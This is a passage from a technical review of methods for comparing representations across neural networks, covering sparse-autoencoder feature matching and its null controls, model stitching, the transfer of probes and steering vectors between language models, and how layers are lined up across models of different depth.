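Matching takes the best of many candidates, and the best of many chance correlations can be fairly high. If two features have roughly Gaussian activity and no relation to each other, their correlation over n inputs is typically about 1/√n. The largest of m such correlations is about

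√(2 ln m / n).

With 16,384 candidates and 1,000 inputs, this gives 0.14, more than four times the typical value for a single pair. A million inputs would reduce it to 0.004.

SAE features are far from Gaussian, because they are zero on nearly every token. Two features that each fire once, on the same token, have a correlation of exactly 1, however strongly each fires. If every candidate fired on one random token out of 1,000, about 16 of the 16,384 would perfectly match any given feature that also fired once.

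A frequency-matched null deals with this by keeping each feature's firing pattern and changing only its timing. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) used such a null to match features between models that had processed episodes of the television series *Friends*. It shifted all of one model's activity by the same number of time steps, wrapping the end round to the start, and repeated the whole search for partners at every shift. Repeating the search is essential, as in the shuffling test for whole representations. A feature that fires once still fires once after the shift, so the null also produces perfect correlations, and a perfect score based on one firing no longer counts as evidence.

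Another safeguard is to choose each feature's partner on one set of texts and measure the correlation on another. For unrelated Gaussian features, the correlation then falls from 0.14 to about zero, give or take 0.03. Rare features have to fire together again on the new tokens. If they never fire there, the test is uninformative, so it helps to set a minimum number of firings. Ognev and colleagues required 50 in one of their comparisons.

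### Agreement that needs no training

A real match between features can still reveal little about what the networks learned. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared SAE features in Pythia-160M with those in a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba uses a running memory instead of attention, but both models had the same tokeniser and training text. Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their best Mamba matches, and more than 30% had a match above 0.95.

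Pairs with a correlation near 1 were mostly very simple features that responded to a single token, such as a digit, a punctuation mark or a suffix. The closest matches are often the least surprising, since any model that processes the same tokens could have such features. For more complex features, the correlation was usually between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that two features for the same complex theme may respond most strongly to different examples of it.

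Such features can also be found in untrained models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled feature from the texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which tokens activate the feature. In the largest model, these predictions were about as accurate for the random versions as for the trained one. Accuracy was near chance in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, which removed any consistent link between tokens and activations.

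The structure of text can explain this. Suppose that an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the few things present in the text and is otherwise zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The dictionary changes from D to WD, but z stays the same. So SAEs trained on two random networks could find features that fire on exactly the same tokens, even though neither network has learned anything. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that these can preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it.

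Features did differ in the later layers, where those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens and those in the random versions still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores fail to show this difference, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

An untrained-network control repeats the analysis on networks with random weights, using the same texts, SAE recipe and matching rule. This removes only the learning and keeps the correspondence between inputs, which shuffling breaks to measure chance agreement.

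The choice of control matters because two untrained networks can agree a great deal. Usama and Chang (2026), *Convergence Without Understanding*, found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concluded that architecture accounts for much of the apparent convergence. But they used only 800 reasoning problems, and with that few inputs the width effect described earlier would by itself give two unrelated representations of width 4,096 a CKA of about 0.84.

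*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) provides better evidence because it compares local neighbourhoods, which largely avoids that effect. Neighbourhood overlap was 0.4 to 0.8 between untrained language models from the same family, about 0.35 between untrained models from different families, and 0.2 to 0.4 between trained and untrained models. Training had therefore replaced much of the structure that random weights produce, so agreement between trained models may reflect different structure from agreement between untrained ones.

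A sharper control is to match a trained network's features against an untrained network's. When Lan and colleagues did this with Pythia-70m, about 1% of feature pairs passed their filters. The fairer comparison is with the 2% to 4% that passed in their other experiments with SAEs of this quality, rather than with their usual 20%, because the SAEs in this control had seen far less training data than most of the others. The very low SVCCA and RSA scores of the few remaining pairs are stronger evidence that learning mattered.

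Untrained networks do not always produce false positives. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 features in the raw dimensions of three language models. None reached the paper's threshold in untrained versions of the Qwen and Gemma models, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing the null to fit the claim. For example, researchers can randomise a single block or use a partly trained checkpoint instead of randomising the whole network. The checkpoint would be the better comparison for showing that a feature arises late in training.

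### Agreement built in by the method

Some methods train a single dictionary on several models at once. In a crosscoder, each feature has one activation value but a separate decoder vector for each model, and researchers usually call a feature shared if these vectors have similar lengths. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that this training favours shared features, because the loss rewards features that help reconstruct both models' activations.

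*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares an ordinary five-layer language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the standard crosscoder overestimates sharing, but that is doubtful because separately trained models have no reason to use the same direction for the same content. Their improved version reserves some features as shared from the start and gives them the same vector in both models. It classed 18,940 of 23,076 features (82%) as shared, partly because some had been reserved as shared in advance.

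Ognev and colleagues' experiments show how much agreement a training method can add. Their loss includes a term that rewards the dictionary when one model's feature activity can reconstruct another model's activations. Removing this term barely changed how well the dictionary described each model, from 94.5% to 94.3% of the quality of a separate SAE. But the median correlation between a feature's activity in different models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and of the 50 tokens that activated a feature most in each model, the number in common fell from 20 to 10.

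Even without that reward, the method still encouraged agreement, because training forced all four models to use the same set of active features for each piece of text. A partial check is to select features separately for each model at test time. In the final SharedSAE, the overlap barely changed, from 33.5 of 50 tokens to 31.5. For an earlier method called SPARC, it fell from 34 to 0. Ognev and colleagues attribute this drop to the models using different amounts of the dictionary, not to differences in what the features mean. The number of SPARC features counted also rose from about 7,000 to 29,000, so the two overlap figures cover different sets of features.

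*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further, using a loss that directly rewards the same features for firing in every model. Such dictionaries are useful because a description written once may serve for several models. Their success shows that one set of features can describe the models, but not that the models learned those features separately.

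### The same feature in a different role

A match that passes all these checks is good evidence that the networks represent the same feature, but it does not show where the feature is in each network, how each network computes it or what later layers do with it. If the search covers all layers, the best match may come from any of them. The networks may also compute the feature from different intermediate results, as the two XOR networks do.

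Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested what later layers do with matched features in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li used pairs of SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model with different seeds, ablated a feature from one SAE and, separately, its match from the other, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair of features passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

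Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Both SAEs described the same network, so differences between networks cannot explain the failures.

At the ablated layer, the error between two features is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activities across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even with the most favourable r, the error cannot be lower than 1 − c²ρ². Two features at the common matching threshold of c = 0.7 therefore have an error of at least 0.51, twice the limit, even if they fire in exactly the same places. Features with identical directions also exceed the limit if ρ is below 0.87. Li found that this simple formula predicted the result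 of the full test for all but 1.3% of pairs at most.

The choice of SAE can matter even for features that respond to a single token. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared such features for the same tokens in the same language model and found that whether the model depended on them varied with the type of SAE.

Shared features seem to play partly similar roles in different models. Ognev and colleagues scored the effect of these features on each model's output, and the scores had an average correlation of 0.48 across pairs of models.

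Usama and Chang argue for a sharper split between what models share and what they use. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model's answer would be correct, then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Because the probe captured little shared information, this small effect is weak evidence that models don't use what they share.

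### When a poor instrument hides agreement

Failing to find matches can also mislead. When Wang and colleagues compared Pythia and Mamba using individual neurons instead of SAE features, they found almost no similarity.

A badly trained SAE can have a similar effect. Lan and colleagues compared layers within Pythia-70m and found notable similarity between middle and later layers when the SAEs had trained on 8.2 billion tokens. Some of those pairs of layers, in the same model, showed almost no similarity when the SAEs had trained on 100 million tokens.

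Small text samples also make features appear more specific to one model than they are. In a sample of 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues found features that only one of their four models seemed to use. When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of these features still seemed specific to one model, while 36% were shared and 42% fell below the minimum level of use.

Crosscoders can overstate differences between models too, despite their bias towards shared features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that artefacts of the training penalty affected most of the features that one common type of crosscoder labelled as unique to a chat model. A missing feature is therefore convincing evidence of a difference only if the same method reliably finds that feature in a second SAE trained on the same model.

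### A checklist for claims about shared features

Wang and colleagues' study answers most of the questions below well. It provides good evidence that replacing attention with Mamba's memory changes little about which features a small language model has, but weaker evidence about how much of the agreement the models had to learn.

| What to check | Pythia compared with Mamba |
|---|---|
| Denominator: how many features does the share refer to? | All 294,912 Pythia features, 24,576 in each of 12 layers |
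| Selection rule: how did the researchers choose them? | They included every feature |
| Null: what do unrelated or untrained networks score? | Neurons scored close to zero, but this does not show what SAE features of untrained networks would score |
| Within-model ceiling: how well does the method agree with itself? | 0.81 for two SAEs on one Pythia model and 0.76 for two Pythia seeds, against 0.74 for Pythia and Mamba |
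| Number of models: how many independent networks does the claim rest on? | One model of each design, with a further check on a third design, RWKV |
| Causal test: does ablating a feature and its match have the same effect? | The matches rest on correlation alone |

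## Testing shared content by moving it between networks

A strong correlation between two features doesn't show that either network could use the other's. A more demanding test is to convert something found in one network for use in a second and check whether it still works. Suppose a probe on model A picks out French landmarks. A researcher can run A and B on several thousand ordinary texts, fit a linear map from B's activations to A's, and apply A's probe to B's converted activations for new landmarks. If the probe still picks out the French ones, B's activations contain that information too.

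The choice of map matters, because a map with enough freedom can create the very content it is supposed to carry over.

### Joining halves of two networks

Model stitching moves a whole layer of activations at once. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned it into a general test of similarity:

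1. Cut two trained networks after layer ℓ. Keep the lower half of one (the sender) and the upper half of the other (the receiver), and freeze both.
2. Put a small trainable layer between them, usually a linear one.
3. Train only that layer, on the receiver's task.
4. Subtract the receiver's own error from the stitched network's error. The difference is the stitching penalty.

Bansal and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different seeds could be stitched at every layer with at most about 3% extra error. Classifiers whose lower layers were trained without labels could be stitched to ordinary ones with at most 5% extra error. In one such comparison, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the extra error never exceeded 3%. The two measures can disagree because a stitching layer can discard directions that the receiver does not need, whereas CKA counts them.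 As a control, the team used an untrained network as the sender, and the extra error was high, especially at later layers.

Unlike similarity scores, stitching results can depend on which network supplies the lower layers. Lower layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved the performance of a network trained on 10,000 when stitched into it. Bansal and colleagues took their results as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and that better networks learn better versions of them.

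### Stitching coloured patches to a digit classifier

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed when the two halves represent entirely different things. Their receiver had learned to recognise greyscale handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and their sender had learned to classify plain patches of colour. They trained the stitching layer on the patches, with each colour standing for one digit, and the stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried. The patches contained no digits, so the sender could not have passed on any information about digit shapes.

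They then replaced the sender with clusters of random noise, one per class, which they stitched into a classifier trained on ImageNet. Accuracy was 4% to 5% at the two earliest stitching points, 97% at the third, and 100% at all later points. The classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 76%.

This is possible because an affine map (a linear map plus a fixed shift) can send ten points in general position to any ten targets, provided the vectors have at least nine entries. If the sender separates ten classes into tight clusters, the stitching layer can therefore move each cluster to where the receiver will classify it correctly, regardless of what distinguished the classes in the sender. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise more widely around each cluster's centre, accuracy fell, as this explanation predicts. The untrained sender in the 2021 control probably failed because it did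 not separate the classes well, so the control cannot distinguish shared content from good separation.

Some stitches failed. A network trained on pictures with misleading textures reached at most 49% when stitched into the ordinary ImageNet classifier. But failures are also hard to interpret, because training may not find a working map between two networks even when one exists. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that large vision models stitch reliably once the stitching layer is trained suitably.

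### Changing what the stitching layer learns

Much of the problem comes from training the layer to produce correct answers. According to *Model Alignment Search* (2025), a stitching layer trained on behaviour only needs to produce a small set of activations that suffice for that behaviour, and can ignore the natural variation in the receiver's own activations. Direct matching instead trains the layer to reproduce the activations the receiver would have had on the same input.

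Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested the two objectives within individual networks, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Direct matching passed this test every time, while stitches trained on the task passed 64% of the time in one type of image classifier and 24% in another. They attribute the failures to activations that are unlike any the receiver normally produces but still lead it to the right answer.

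Even direct matching can fail to reveal that networks rely on different cues. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, used a sender trained on photographs with an added coloured pixel that revealed the class. In the deep layers, this sender appeared highly similar to a normal classifier under ordinary stitching, whichever objective they used.

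Their solution exploits what the sender ignores. For each photograph x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations are nearly the same as for x. Call the result x′. They then train the stitching layer T on these images instead of the photographs. If f is the sender's lower half and g the receiver's, direct matching now gives

T(f(x′)) ≈ g(x′).

Since f(x′) ≈ f(x), the layer will also output roughly g(x′) when it receives the real photograph, x. This output is correct only if the receiver also treats x and x′ alike. Similarity dropped to chance for the sender that relied on the coloured pixel, but dropped less for a network that differed from the receiver only in its seed.

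This is a better test of whether two classifiers use the same information, but it is strict because it also penalises differences in what they ignore. It does not work if the stitching layer is trained only on class labels, which contain no information about how the receiver represents x′. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check it against, and they tested only image classifiers.

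A few well-placed clusters would not be enough for a stitch between language models to work well, because the receiving model has to predict which of tens of thousands of possible tokens comes next, in widely varied contexts. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps by direct matching between two models of different sizes from the same family. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

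| Models | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller stitched into larger | Larger stitched into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone, but the other five combinations are clearly worse than either of their parent models. Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models, which is fair only for the first combination. An affine map preserves much of what the later layers need, but not all of it, even within a family.

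### Carrying probes and steering vectors across

Moving a single direction between networks allows a more specific claim. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts, such as positive and negative reviews.

Probes and steering vectors need different conversions. Suppose the map h_B ≈ Mh_A + b converts network A's activations to network B's. Adding a steering vector δ to h_A changes the converted activation to Mh_A + Mδ + b, a difference of Mδ, so the steering vector for B is Mδ. A probe on A computes a score wᵀh_A. Applying it to B requires a second map, h_A ≈ Nh_B + c, from B's activations to A's. The score becomes wᵀNh_B plus a constant, so the probe for B is Nᵀw. If the map is a pure rotation, N is the transpose of M, and both rules multiply the vector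 by M.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) keeps the map's shift b when it transfers steering vectors from small models to large ones. This adds the same component to every transferred vector, whatever the concept. Putting a random vector through the same map would show how much of the effect comes from that component.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probing and steering directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 neutral texts unrelated to the two concepts they tested, truthfulness and sentiment. The three models form six ordered pairs, which makes twelve cases across the two concepts. They compared all steering vectors at the same level of side effect, measured as the change in predictions on neutral text, so that a vector could not score well merely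 by disrupting the model more.

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of the 12 cases. However, nine cases were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The probes were also so accurate that their scores had little room to differ. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79%, still more than the steering vectors in nine of the 12 cases.

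Some of the steering loss may come from the maps instead of the models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about the concepts. Armstrong and colleagues' result also suggests this, since the effect of the refusal direction they transferred nearly doubled once the fitting data included a few relevant prompts.

Results for a third concept, "unknown", show why a random control is needed. Steering each model with its own "I don't know" vector made it decline to answer more of the questions it had previously got wrong with low confidence. The share it declined rose by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, compared with 7, 9 and 1 for random directions with the same side effect. Vectors from another model produced 30% to 79% of the rise achieved by the model's own vector, so the weakest may do little better than a random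 direction.

A successful probe transfer does not guarantee that steering will work, because later layers must also respond to the direction. Even within one model, steering with the best truthfulness probe shifted the answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between averages.

Average transfer results can hide complete failures. Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language of a model's replies and moved them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. The results fell into two groups, with the transferred vector working nearly as well as the native one for some European languages and hardly at all for others.

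### One dictionary for four models

An SAE turns activations into thousands of features at once, so a dictionary that worked for several models would move far more content than a single direction. SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, has one dictionary of 32,768 features for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 512, say, is meant to represent the same thing in all four. Training works as follows:

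1. Align the text. One tokeniser may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". The method extends each model's stretch of tokens until all four cover the same text, then records the activations at the last token of each stretch.
2. Encode. Model m's encoder converts its activation vector x_m into a list of feature strengths, a_m = ReLU(W_m(x_m − b_m) + c).
3. Select 128 features. Half the time the models choose jointly: the method adds up a_m/‖a_m‖ over the four models and keeps the 128 largest entries. Otherwise one model, picked at random, chooses for all.
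4. Decode. Each model's decoder reconstructs that model's activations from its own strengths for the selected features. It must also reconstruct them from the other models' strengths, after rescaling.

Dividing by ‖a_m‖ weights the models equally. Without this step, Gemma had 93% of the total weight because its activations are much larger than the other models'.

When features were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average. Dedicated SAEs, one per model, explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary kept 96.6% of their performance. Putting SharedSAE's reconstructions back into the models harmed their predictions only slightly more than using the dedicated SAEs' reconstructions.

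### Choosing together and choosing alone

Joint selection builds in agreement, and the effect can be large. Suppose a joint vote selects a feature on 1% of tokens and sets it to zero everywhere else. Let its strength on the selected tokens average 1 in both models, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and let the two models' strengths be completely unrelated. The correlation over all tokens is then

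(0.01 − 0.01²) / (0.01 × 1.09 − 0.01²) ≈ 0.92.

The selection rule forces the zeros to coincide. When features are selected separately for each model, using only that model's activations, a high correlation requires the feature to be selected on the same tokens in each model. People would also use the dictionary this way, with just one model running.

| Dictionary | Variance explained, joint choice | Variance explained, each alone | Median correlation, joint choice | Median correlation, each alone |
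|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE | 79.9% | 80.3% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 73.2% | 61.3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| USAE | – | 76.0% | – | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 83.1% | – | 0.43 |

SPARC, an earlier method, always selects features jointly across models during training. In USAE, another earlier method, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and every model decodes it. SPARC has the highest correlation when features are selected jointly, but that correlation disappears when features are selected separately for each model. The correlations for both methods come from shorter training runs than their variance figures.

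SharedSAE's correlation of 0.79 is 1.8 times the 0.43 for separate SAEs. This ratio overstates how much more similar the models are than the separate SAEs suggest, because part of the gap comes from using separate dictionaries. Even two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds reach only 0.77 when matched in the same way. SharedSAE avoids this mismatch, and its training also directly rewards agreement.

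When 128 features are selected separately for each of the four models at each position, an average of 59 are common to all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These shared features alone explain 72.5% of the variance. So the models share most of what the dictionary captures, even though more than half of the features selected for each model are missing from at least one of the other selections.

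Descriptions of features also transfer between models, but the evidence covers only a minority of features. Ognev and colleagues automatically generated one description per feature and scored how clearly it identified the feature in each model. About 17% of the descriptions scored at least 0.9 out of 1 in at least one model, and these averaged 0.85 across all four models. The score most closely tied to the models' behaviour was much lower, at 0.21, and agreed less well between models. A description written for one model is therefore a reasonable guide to when the feature fires in another, but not to what it does there.

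### Attaching a new model

To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and the original encoders and decoders, which leaves existing descriptions unchanged. They then train only an encoder, decoder and biases for the new model. The original models select the features half the time, and the new model selects them the other half.

Each of the four models, when left out in turn and attached later, reached about 98% of the performance of its own dedicated SAE. Qwen3.5-2B, which uses linear attention in three of every four blocks, reached 97%. The share was only 43% when the original models made every selection during training, because the new encoder never learned to make selections itself. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer outside the original group, slightly exceeded its dedicated SAE.

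This is useful in practice, but it is a weaker test of universality than it may seem. The new encoder amounts to 32,768 probes, trained on millions of positions to find features already learned from other models. Success shows that the new model's activations contain those features, but not that a dictionary trained on that model alone would have found them. Running the same test on an untrained network would show how much of this success depends on the model being trained.

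Ognev and colleagues also tried a stricter way of attaching Gemma, which helps separate the contribution of the features from that of training. They mapped Gemma's activations linearly into one of the original models and used that model's encoder and decoder instead of training new ones. The correlation with the other models' features fell only from 0.79 to 0.72, but the variance explained, as a share of what the dedicated SAE explains, fell from 98% to 69%. Most of the agreement on when features fire therefore survives a linear map, while accurate reconstruction depends on training a new encoder and decoder.

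### How much work the map does

If a network's activations contain only the two bits a and b, no linear map can compute XOR from them, but a map with two ReLU neurons can, as the XOR networks did earlier. A researcher who used the ReLU map would conclude that the network represents XOR, even though the map computed it. The more flexible the map, the easier it is to make this mistake, so a transfer that works under a restrictive map is stronger evidence of shared content.

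Mapping activations from one model to another through SharedSAE's features explained 73% of the variance in the target model's activations, compared with 61% for a linear map. But this mapping includes a nonlinear selection step, and the whole system has 478 million trained parameters, so the improvement may reflect that extra flexibility as well as shared features.

A rotation is far more restrictive than a general linear map because it cannot stretch or suppress any direction. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested how much this restriction reduces the effect of directions moved between networks. For each word, they estimated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two language models on 6,000 words, then steered the second model with the converted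 directions for 300 other words. The rotation was 92% as effective as an unrestricted linear map. They also used rotations to convert word directions for image classifiers that had never been trained on text, where the converted directions raised the matching object's score above almost all others.

These directions depend partly on the output vectors that the models assign to words, which are similar across models. Across model families, CKA was 0.64 for the output vectors alone, 0.78 for the directions in late layers, and 0.002 when the words were shuffled. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map using only output vectors, and finds that steering vectors transferred with this map mostly behave like the originals in Llama 3 and GPT-2 models.

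Murphy and Brostow conclude that models converge in how they act on their representations as well as in the representations themselves. This conclusion applies to the overall effect of a direction on the output, because their method condenses all the later layers into one average matrix. Two models could still produce the same effect by different steps.

A transfer also doesn't show where content arises, because the researcher chooses which layers to connect. Sadeghi and Becker read each model at about 44% of its depth, and Ognev and colleagues at about 85%. Chen and colleagues searched for the layer of the second model that best matched a given layer of the first. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, models A and B look up the city at different words, but the final token would still carry "Paris" late in both networks, and a direction for "Paris" could transfer perfectly between them.

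## Comparing where it is processed: layers and components

Suppose two models both retrieve the city where a landmark is located, and intervening on this step has its largest effect in layer 4 of the 12-layer model A and layer 8 of the 36-layer model B. Whether these count as the same place depends on how a researcher matches the two models' layers.

The simplest way to compare locations in two models is by layer number. Another is to divide each layer number by the model's total number of layers, which gives a fraction of depth. Researchers can also use functional landmarks, which are layers where some recognisable step begins or ends. For example, if the first three layers of both models join pieces of words into words, and the last three turn the result into a prediction, there are 6 layers in between in A and 30 in B.

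| Way of lining up | Model A | Model B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute layer | 4 | 8 | B retrieves the city later |
| Fraction of depth | 0.33 | 0.22 | B retrieves it earlier |
| Position between landmarks | 1st of 6 layers | 5th of 30 layers | Both retrieve it one sixth of the way through |

Comparing layers by fraction of depth assumes that every processing step takes up the same share of the layers in a deeper model as in a shallower one. Aligning layers by landmarks allows those shares to differ, but requires finding the landmarks in each model with the same test.

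Another method pairs each layer with the layer of the other network whose activations are most similar. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that this often leaves many layers unmatched while a few receive most of the pairings. It instead matches all the layers jointly, and each layer can divide its weight among several layers of the other network. One layer of a shallow network then often corresponds to several neighbouring layers of a deeper one. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) also allows for this by comparing each layer with a window of layers.

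### Which layers resemble each other

Wolfram and Schein (2025) compared every layer of each of 24 language models with every layer of the other 23 in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. The models came from five companies and had 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured similarity using mKNN with ten neighbours on 2,048 web texts.

In one example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of a text's ten nearest neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six. But layers 10 and 30 of Llama shared none. Many of the neighbours in the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, while Wolfram and Schein found no such superficial link between those in the later layers. Models thus seem to pass through a similar sequence of representations rather than hold one shared representation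 throughout.

Across the 24 models, the most similar layers tended to be at similar relative depths, but the match was loose. In the example, layers 10 and 20 are 31% and 48% of the way through their models. When Wolfram and Schein compared an 80-layer Llama model with a 32-layer Mistral model, the early layers corresponded almost one to one, while many middle layers of the larger model corresponded to a few in the smaller.

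In their statistical test, similarity was higher near the diagonal, where depths correspond, for every pair of models. But the test uses a wider diagonal band when the models differ in depth. For the 80-layer and 32-layer models, the band covers 61% of all layer pairs, so passing the test is only weak evidence that similar layers sit at exactly proportional depths.

Middle layers were about as similar across models as early and late ones, even though theory guarantees agreement only near the output. The pattern depends on the texts, and it was weak when one model received English passages and the other received their German translations.

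Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found the same tendency with a different method. They fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version, and the maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. The maps show that similar content appears in a similar order, but not that the models compute it by the same steps. The comparison also covers only one model family.

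### Stages of processing

If models pass through similar sequences, it should be possible to name the stages. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones. Removing the first layer was catastrophic, but the middle layers tolerated both changes well. From these and other measurements they proposed four stages:

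- Detokenisation: early attention gathers nearby tokens into words and names.
- Feature engineering: the model builds up features of the text but makes little progress towards a prediction.
- Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many neurons raise the probability of plausible next tokens.
- Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress unlikely candidates.

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that a particular kind of token may be processed differently. Detokenisation is the easiest stage to use as a landmark. Busigin and Pinter (*Inside the LLM Word Factory*, 2026) traced it to layer 1 of Llama2-7B, where attention brings in a signal from the earlier pieces of a word and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece.

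Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) suggest in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that not all of the stages get longer in deeper models. They trained a map at each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models to predict the next token from the residual stream, then measured how much the directions each map relied on changed from one layer to the next. The directions changed quickly in the early layers, remained fairly stable through the middle and changed quickly again near the end.

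For every ten layers added to a Qwen model, the opening phase grew by about one layer, the middle by nine and the closing phase by none. In OLMo2, the figures were 2.6, 6.2 and 1.1. If this holds generally, matching layers by their fraction of total depth will misalign the opening and closing phases of models that differ greatly in depth. For models of 28 and 48 layers, like the pair that Csordás and colleagues compared, the error would be only about four layers, which may be why proportional depth works well for that pair.

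The evidence for these phases is only correlational, and the method places one boundary in each half of the network, so it always produces three phases. Csordás and colleagues, who intervened on the models' layers, describe two halves instead. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half still affected the current prediction but had little effect on later tokens. The number of stages depends on the measurement, but in all three accounts models assemble their input in early layers and settle the prediction in late ones.

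Attempts to locate specific content on this scale give mixed results. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that family relations become readable about two thirds of the way through, at a depth that is consistent within model families but varies between them. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) puts the best layer for judging whether an answer is correct at 60% to 70% of depth in five models. But it tested no depth shallower than 60%, so the agreement is partly a result of which layers it tested. It also treats Qwen-2.5-7B as having 32 layers instead of 28, so that model's best layer, number 22, is actually at 79% of depth.

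### Where a model contains information and where it needs it

"The model represents the city in layer 20" can mean that a probe can read the city there, that a probe reads it better there than at any other layer, or that removing it there changes the answer. These criteria often hold at different layers. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so information can remain readable long after the last layer that uses it.

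This also makes it hard to identify the best layer for a probe. Sadeghi and Becker found that, from three eighths of the way up the model, the score of their best probes varied by at most 0.04 between layers (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a probe separated navigation problems from logic problems perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although the intervention under study had its largest effect at layer 5. The two kinds of problem differ plainly in wording, so a perfect score is unsurprising and gives no information about location.

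In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches in both directions. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count shapes. This kind of model divides an image into patches, each with its own activation vector, and produces its answer from an extra vector called the CLS token.

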